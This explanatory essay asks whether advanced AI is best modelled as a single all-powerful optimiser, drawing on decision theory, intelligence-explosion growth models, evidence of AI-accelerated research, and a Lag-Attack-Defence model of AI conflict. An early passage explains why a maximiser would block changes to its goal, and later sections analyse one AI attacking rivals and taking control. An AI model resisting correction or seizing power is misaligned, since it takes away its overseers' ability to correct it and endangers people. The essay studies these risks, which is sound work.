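# Is Advanced AI Best Modelled as a Single All-Powerful Optimiser?

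## What does it mean to model AI as a single all-powerful optimiser?

Much of the early writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about a single imagined machine that is far more capable than any person, has no rivals, cannot be stopped, and uses all its abilities to pursue a goal that never changes. This machine is an optimiser, a system that picks whatever action it expects to score highest on some measure of outcomes. In the usual example, the machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal gives it no reason not to. Writers on AI risk have used this model to argue that a small mistake in a machine's goal could be disastrous, and to ask which moral theories would be safe to give to a powerful machine.

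The model makes four assumptions. First, a single agent directs everything that matters, so other AIs can be ignored. Second, no human, state or rival machine can stop it. Third, it maximises, always taking the action with the best expected score rather than settling for one that is good enough. Fourth, neither its owners nor its own experience will change its goal.

Any of these can hold without the others. A chess program comes close to maximising a fixed goal, but anyone can unplug it. A dictator who has defeated every rival may be unstoppable but have goals that change from week to week. Fifty machines could each maximise a fixed goal while limiting one another's power.

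### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, defines maximising precisely. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

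Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory, and its utility is the number of tonnes of paperclips it makes. It can keep the present production line, with a 90% chance of making 100 tonnes and a 10% chance of making 50. Or it can rebuild the factory to an untried design, with an even chance of making 200 tonnes or nothing.

- Keep the line: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95
- Rebuild: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100

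The maximiser rebuilds the factory, despite a 50% risk of making nothing. Now suppose the utility function counts only the first 100 tonnes. Keeping the line is still worth 95, but rebuilding is worth only 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the same maximiser leaves the factory alone. It took the risk before because of how its utility function valued output. A machine that accepted any plan worth at least 90 would also have a utility function, but it would not be a maximiser. Without the cap, it might choose either plan.

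A machine can be a maximiser without having a fixed goal. If its owner swaps the uncapped count for the capped one overnight, it maximises on both days, but its goal has changed. But a machine that judged the swap by its current, uncapped count would rate it as a loss, because the swap leads to 95 expected tonnes instead of 100. It would block the swap if it foresaw it and was able to. A maximiser's goal may therefore become fixed once nobody can overrule the machine, even if its designers meant to keep the goal open to revision.

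### From Good to *Superintelligence*

The parts of the model came together over several decades. A timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) goes back to a 1951 remark by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing, who wrote of machines in the plural, thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should "expect the machines to take control".

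The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. He meant this as a forecast, and called it more probable than not that the machine would arrive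 within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

Good's argument, if it works, gives a reason to expect machines far more capable than people, but a much weaker reason to expect one machine far more capable than all the others, because a second project could be going through the same intelligence explosion a few months behind. The argument also doesn't assume anything about the machine's goals.

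Good had considered the number of machines three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He also thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to join themselves into one, and he saw this as a possible route to world government. If the machines communicated closely enough, he added, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

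The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An AI could fill this role, but so could a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and punished those who broke it. A singleton may also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid an arms race.

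A singleton is a much weaker notion than an all-powerful optimiser. A world republic that changes its policies at each election is a singleton, but it has no fixed goal to maximise.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) named this machine a "superoptimizer" in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a book chapter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. A superoptimizer is far better than humans at achieving its goals, whatever they are. They avoided the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with virtues like honesty. They compared the machine to a "Golem Genie", an imagined genie of unstoppable power that enforces to the letter whichever moral theory someone gives it.

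Two of Muehlhauser and Helm's footnotes bear directly on the four assumptions. In one, they explain that they speak of a single AI "for simplicity". They grant that several AIs might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades, but they have no space in the chapter to discuss that case. In the other, they specify that the AI's goal is a utility function that assigns value to states of the world. They set aside the reinforcement learners of the time, which maximise a reward signal and might therefore seize control of the signal and neglect the world. They cite a line of earlier researchers, beginning with Good, for the claim that humans could not stop the AI, but they offer no such support for the assumption that there is only one AI. They make that assumption to simplify the exposition, which is reasonable as long as nobody later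 treats it as a finding.

Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the number of AIs as a separate question, with one chapter on "decisive strategic advantage" and another on "multipolar scenarios". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary for an online reading group, reports Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether any one project would gain such an advantage and whether the project would then use it to form a singleton. A catastrophe requires neither, because an AI could wreck civilisation and be destroyed in the process without ever having dominated the world.

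*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, lists the premises of the book's central argument. One is that an early superintelligence would be able to take control of any resource on earth, including humans. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's abilities do not determine its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence. A critic can accept the orthogonality thesis and still deny that any AI would be able to take control.

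Later writers call an outcome unipolar when one agent holds decisive power, and multipolar when several hold it and check one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein frame the choice in terms of AI alone, with either a single superintelligence shaping the future or several doing so through cooperation and conflict. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats unipolar and multipolar as the ends of a wide spectrum, and its example of the unipolar extreme is a single superintelligent system controlled by one global authority. This example leaves unclear whether the system or the authority holds the power.

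### Copies, owners and agents

The number of agents can differ from the number of programs. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, and as Grace points out, different parties may control them. A bank and its competitor can rent the same model and use their copies against each other. Together the copies might produce more than all of humanity and still not form a strategic unit, because they don't follow a single plan. Good's linked oracles are the reverse case, in which separate machines from rival countries come to act as one.

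The dominant agent can also be a group of people. Grace's summary separates the group that works on an AI project from the group that controls it, which may be a handful of directors or a government. If one company gains a decisive strategic advantage with AI that does exactly what the company's directors order, the company is the dominant agent and the AI is its instrument. The AI pursues whatever the directors currently want, which can change as they quarrel, retire or change their minds. They can also tell it to stop. If the AI itself holds the advantage and answers to nobody, its course can't be changed in any of these ways.

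A dominant company is not necessarily safer than a dominant AI, since obedient AI would serve a tyrant as readily as anyone else. But the danger from the company depends on who gives the orders and who can remove those people, while the danger from the AI depends on what goal it ended up with. According to Grace, Bostrom also thought that a machine with such a lead would be more likely than a group of people to use it to form a singleton. If so, the restraint that human groups have sometimes shown when they held a lead is weak evidence about how a machine would act.

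### Four pictures of advanced AI

Concrete cases make the assumptions easier to tell apart, so the table compares the superoptimiser with three other pictures of a world with very capable AI. The first is the engineer Eric Drexler's model of a market of narrow services, in which many separate systems each do a bounded task for whoever pays. In the second, the data centre, one company runs a large workforce of AI copies. In the third, AI firms compete with one another across the whole economy.

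| Picture | One agent? | Nobody can stop it? | Maximises? | Fixed goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market of narrow AI services | No | No; buyers can drop any service | At most within each task | No; buyers set new tasks |
| Data centre under one company | If all the copies serve one plan | Only if the company has overpowered its rivals and lost control itself | Not necessarily | No, as long as the company can give new orders |
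| Economy of competing AI firms | No | Any one firm, no; the whole economy, perhaps | Roughly, for profit | Roughly, while competition lasts |

The data centre is the hardest case to classify. To outsiders, it may look much like the superoptimiser, because a rival firm or a small country could be as helpless against a well-directed workforce of machines as against a single machine. To the company's own managers, it looks like a staff whose tasks end and whose instructions they can revise. Whether the model fits depends on how closely the copies coordinate, whose orders they follow, and what happens when someone tries to switch them off.

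The economy of competing firms is clearly not a single agent, but it comes close to meeting other criteria. A firm that spends heavily on anything besides growth may lose ground to firms that do not, so competition could push all of them towards something like a single fixed goal that none of them chose. Stopping one firm would be easy, but its competitors would take over its customers, and stopping all of them would require coordination that this world lacks.

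People could also fare badly there without any takeover. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. They mostly complement human labour, and wages rise with computer productivity. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as computers come to replace human labour more than they complement it. This can happen without any machine gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Showing that a single all-powerful optimiser is unlikely would therefore remove one danger, but others, such as falling wages, would remain.

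### Forecasts and worst cases

Some people use the model to forecast how AI will turn out. Others use it as a worst case for planning, much as an engineer designs a dam for a flood that will probably not come in the dam's lifetime. If such an AI is improbable, the forecast fails, but preparing for it still makes sense if it is likely enough and bad enough.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took the second attitude in the discussion under Grace's post. He considered how a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them if some neglected resource, such as AI research capacity, suddenly became the one that mattered. He judged this "not too likely" but worth thinking about. Bostrom, by contrast, did make a forecast in his early note. He considered it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the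 long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. But his forecast has no date and covers world republics as well as machines, so it is only limited support for the prediction that one AI will take control.

The choice between the two readings affects what people do. Someone who is confident that the first successful project will control the future has a reason to race to be first, even if that makes the project less safe. There is no similar reason to hurry for someone who only wants to guard against that possibility, but there is reason to check the machine's goals very carefully and preserve ways of stopping it.

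A single AI may also not be the worst case. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the consequences of several AIs competing "could be even more unpredictable" than those of one. They chose the single AI because it was simpler to discuss, but a precaution that works with one AI may do little when there are several. For example, giving one AI exactly the right goal does not protect against a second AI with a different goal, unless the first is strong enough to restrain it.

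## Could one AI project pull far ahead of the rest?

An AI would have no rivals only if the project that built it got so far ahead that no other project could catch up in time. Whether that could happen depends on how fast AI improves once AIs do the research, and on how easily other projects can copy the leader.

### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected their posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, very large increase in ability.

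Yudkowsky expected a fast and local takeoff, in which a single AI, perhaps built by a small team, could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He based this partly on human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same basic design, but only humans built civilisation, so a few changes to a mind may have enormous effects. He also argued that an AI that improves its own design becomes better at improving it. He thought this feedback loop would almost certainly either die out or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

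Hanson thought ability comes mostly from many pieces of knowledge and small innovations, which no single team can produce faster than everybody else combined. Teams buy, sell, imitate and leak improvements, so the gains spread. The industrial revolution began in Britain, but other countries soon adopted its methods. Hanson thought machine intelligence might let the world economy double in months or weeks instead of every 15 years or so, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with each project depending on many others for tools and parts.

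So they disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could keep the gains to itself. Events since then only partly fit either view. Most of the recent progress has come from applying a few general methods at enormous scale, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a slow accumulation of hand-written knowledge. But the leading systems come from companies with vast data centres, not a small team in a basement, and several companies have built similar systems at about the same time.

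### How AI research could speed itself up

Yudkowsky's point about feedback can be made precise. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined whether AI software could improve ever faster without extra chips. The answer depends largely on r, the number of times software ability doubles each time the total research effort put into AI software so far doubles. Ability here means how much research AIs can do on a fixed stock of chips.

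Suppose AIs do all the research. To double their ability, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AIs do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, that comes to about 0.89, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it comes to about 1.35, and progress slows. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

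| r | Each doubling takes | The eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 4 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 19 years |

The threshold at r = 1 is real, but near it growth speeds up or slows down more gradually than Yudkowsky's choice between dying out and exploding suggests. Each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last if r is 1.1, and 8% more if r is 0.9. For several doublings, either would look much like steady growth.

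The starting speed matters too. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but if the first takes only a month, the first five take about ten months and raise ability 32-fold.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (August 2025) uses a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. When r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and when r is 3.6, it takes about 0.6 times as long. The paper also allows for a burst of speed when AIs first take over the research. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten years.

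These figures rest on thin data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, some above 1 and some below. Researchers estimate r from how much effort went into AI software and how much the software improved, and they have only rough measures of both. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that some of the other inputs were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. The model is most useful for showing what would have to be true for progress to accelerate.

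### What a three-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path three months apart, the leader's advantage depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as able as the follower. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 2^3, or 8, times as able.

A fast takeoff can therefore open a large gap between projects that started out almost level. The leader only needs to reach the fast stretch first, which doesn't require a secret breakthrough. The follower will reach the same level of ability three months later, but by then the leader will have advanced further. Whether an eightfold advantage would be enough to take control may depend on what the leader can do with it in three months.

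The calculation assumes that the follower can't use anything the leader has made. If the follower can rent the leader's model and use it for research, the follower speeds up too, and the lead in months may shrink. If the leader keeps its best model to itself, the lead may grow, because only the leader can use that model for research.

### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, so even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for results. Eth and Davidson considered two bottlenecks: the months needed to train an AI system from scratch and the computing power that experiments use.

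A small change to the growth model shows how much a limit on computing power could matter. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. If AI labour doubles while the stock of chips stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 1.41, the square root of 2. Suppose r is 1.2 when labour and computing power grow together, so that each doubling of ability takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With the chips fixed, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down instead of speeding up.

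Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If each experiment needs half the computing power whenever ability doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments both double, so output doubles too. Their reply is weaker if researchers must test ideas on models as large as the ones they plan to release, since those models tend to grow as fast as the chips allow.

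Another way around the bottleneck is to choose experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

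Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

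The quality of the final results improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. So the newest models were getting much quicker at reaching results that experts could also reach, without a similar jump in the quality of their final results. This matters because a project trying to pull ahead would eventually have to find things that nobody has found. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI judge 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and it classed none as containing an invented component. None of the human submissions contained one either, so the tasks may have given little reason to invent anything.

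The tasks also gave clear and quick feedback, which much research does not. In a smaller test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal is good evidence that computing power for experiments is less of a limit than it was a year ago, but weaker evidence that AIs can already sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves.

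### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how fast the company was improving its models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

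METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an internal index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes.

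METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic was simply using more computing power for training, and found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report several of METR's caveats. The acceleration might not extend to messier work that is hard to grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. And Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

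If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it would be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasoned that better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments, so under her square-root formula labour would have to speed up four to nine times, the square of two to three. Since good ideas also get harder to find, she settled on about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times.

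Her figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters twice as much as experiments, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 4 times the labour, rather than about 6. Staff estimates also vary. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that an earlier model had raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

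METR's evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which is its biggest gap on the question of whether one project could pull ahead. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration came out at 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR offered two explanations for the difference that don't involve Anthropic pulling ahead. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures across the field, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every leading developer now builds such models, so this part of the acceleration gave no single company a lasting lead.

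### How far apart the developers are

Public models from the leading developers have usually been similar in performance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In early 2025, the scores of the top two models differed by 0.7%. The best closed model, which people could use only through its owner's service, was 1.7% ahead of the best open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, down from 8% a year earlier. However, votes by ordinary users are a poor test of difficult research work, and models with similar scores could differ greatly in what they can do for an AI researcher.

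Measuring the lag in time is more useful here. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average, which is the lead used in the example above. Open-weight models had still not caught up a year later. In TasteVal, the recent Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 were not among the best models of their time.

Newer comparisons are harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from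 one jump, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Comparing only public models could likewise miss a widening lead.

Mathematics gives rare evidence of what unreleased models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Anthropic posted its own refutation within days, and said in its paper that its model had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November the two companies published proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, at almost the same time, though Anthropic was first, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

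These results make it unlikely that either company was years ahead of the other in mathematics, since a company that far ahead would probably have solved these problems long before its rival. The results don't rule out a lead of a few months. One company may also have needed far more computing power than the other, or failed at many problems the other could solve. A company with a finished proof might wait to publish it until a rival does, so matching release dates could hide an earlier discovery. And when people hear that somebody has settled a problem, they learn that it is worth another attempt. The results also don't show that the two companies were equally good at AI research, where progress depends on large experiments as well as reasoning.

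### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

It is hard for one AI project to keep its ideas to itself. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its full method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and described how it had trained the model. Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to make others look for a way to do it. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

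Theft could close a gap even faster. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Someone who stole a finished model's files would immediately get much of the benefit of its training, but would still need chips to run it.

A follower can also learn from a leader's model without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it costs much less than finding the same improvements independently. Distillation only works on a model that the follower can question, so it can't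 help a follower catch up with models that a company uses only internally.

Secrecy is therefore one of the main ways to protect a lead. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believed its methods would be useful to rivals. Secrecy also makes the size of a lead hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

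A small pilot study gives some indication of how much a company could gain by keeping its best model for its own researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on this one task. If the result held for research generally, a company that kept such a model to itself would gain a real advantage, but only until a rival built something similar.

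But a company that hides its best model gives up the revenue it could earn from it. Companies use revenue to buy chips, and a company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and put more copies of its AI to work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. Anthropic was the smaller company, so its faster growth helped it catch up. The same process could later widen the gap if one company's revenue kept growing much faster than everyone else's.

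A shortage of chips can stop a developer from using a rival's methods on the same scale, even after copying them. This is especially likely if the bottleneck in AI research is running experiments, which also takes chips. Since 2022, US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips.

Whether one project could pull far ahead also depends on what drives the acceleration. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish growth through better software from growth that also relies on AI to design and manufacture chips. They think an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, since it could happen inside existing data centres. One that involved the whole chip industry would spread power more widely, because no single company or country makes everything that industry needs.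 Hanson's picture of an economy that speeds up together fits a chip-based explosion much better than a software one. If software can improve rapidly without new chips, a small lead could become a large one before suppliers, competitors or governments had time to respond.

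## Could the leader take control from everyone else?

To take control, a project that is far ahead in AI would have to disable all other AI projects, governments and armies, or intimidate them into submission, before they could protect themselves or stop it. Being eight times as capable as a rival would help, but how much depends on how long attack and defence take and what everyone else does in the meantime.

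### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of a contest between two AIs, the Lag-Attack-Defence model. Both AIs can plan, understand how to gain power and want it as a means to their goals. The first AI would benefit from removing the second before it can interfere, so it attacks as soon as it can. The second expects this and prepares a defence. The model uses four lengths of time:

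- Takeoff time runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to start on an attack or a defence.
- Lag is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it takes to plan and put in place a defence.

An "attack" here means any action that permanently takes away the other side's power unless the other side already has a defence.

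Start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. Its attack comes after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The first AI wins if its attack comes first:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is the same on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack < lag + defence

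Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. Counting from the end of the first AI's takeoff, the attack comes on day 6, but the defence would not be ready until day 63. If the lag is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack, and both AIs survive.

Nobody could know these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave each one a normal distribution (a bell curve). The first AI's margin is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time, and it wins if the margin is above zero. The margin is also normally distributed, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three times' squared standard deviations. The table gives each average in days, followed by the standard deviation.

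| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | About 0.003 |

The second result looks too certain because the standard deviations are small. If they were 10, 10 and 3 days, the first AI's chance would be about 20%. Nobody has ever seen such an attack, so nobody can predict its length to within a few days. The two cases illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

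Predicting the winner doesn't always require exact numbers. The first AI wins if either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, and who is 92% sure that at least one of these two conditions holds. That person should put the first AI's chance of winning at 92% or more.

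Leading developers seem to be at most months apart. If the lag between their AIs were also a few months, the first AI would win unless permanently disabling a rival took months. Whether the leader could take control therefore depends mostly on how long an attack would take, which is the factor with the least evidence.

Fast growth can turn a three-month lead into a large gap in ability, and Bostrom argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would favour the leader. In his example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, the leader is six months ahead and reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's fast growth begins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagreed, because takeoff time cancels out in their model, where only timing decides who wins and the AIs' relative abilities don't matter. But they granted that a more advanced AI could attack sooner, and that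 the shape of the takeoff would matter again if a stronger attacker had better odds. Earlier attacks and better odds both seem likely, so the cancellation is weak evidence that a fast takeoff would not help the leader.

### Changing the assumptions

The paper appears to exist only as a draft, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted for comment. In it they drop four of the model's assumptions: that the AIs attack and defend automatically, that the first always attacks and the second always defends, that each knows which is ahead, and that there are only two AIs.

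An AI whose behaviour is not automatic attacks only if it expects more utility from attacking than from leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving the rival alone 40 and a failed attack 20. Attacking is better if the chance of victory is above (40 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 25%. If heavy retaliation would make a failed attack worth −200, the chance must be above 80%. It must also be above 80% if a failed attack is still worth 20 but victory is worth only 45, perhaps because the AI's utility function has a cap, like the one that counted only the first 100 tonnes of paperclips. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concluded that the first AI would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

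In their view, letting either AI attack or defend makes little difference. If the leader chose to defend, the second AI could win only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time. It would also risk having no defence if the leader attacked first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both AIs more cautious. An AI that may be behind is less likely to win by attacking and more likely to need a defence. This uncertainty could easily arise because AI companies are so secretive.

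Extra rivals also make attacking less attractive, because the leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the contests were independent, it would have a 59% chance of beating them all. But the contests might not be independent, because if the rivals used similar software, an attack that worked on one might work on the rest.

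The other assumptions are unchanged. Each step takes both AIs the same amount of time, these times determine the outcome with certainty, neither AI learns what the other has decided, and they meet only once. They also don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defended this last assumption by arguing that the leader would still gain from attacking after the second AI had made concessions, so the second AI has no reason to make any. They accepted that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a bargain, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

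They also doubted that the model fits a conflict between AIs and people. They had cybersecurity in mind, where one attack might eliminate a rival AI and one good defence might hold permanently. Taking power from humanity would be more like a conventional war. So even if the first AI beat every other AI, it might not control everyone else.

### Does attack beat defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued provisionally, based partly on cybersecurity research, that attacks are quicker than defences. One of their sources, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), reached the more mixed conclusion that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

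Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated this with a computer system that has 10 hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker will have on average A × (10 − D) ÷ 10 useful ones.

| Flaws that each side finds | Useful to the attacker |
|---|---|
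| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

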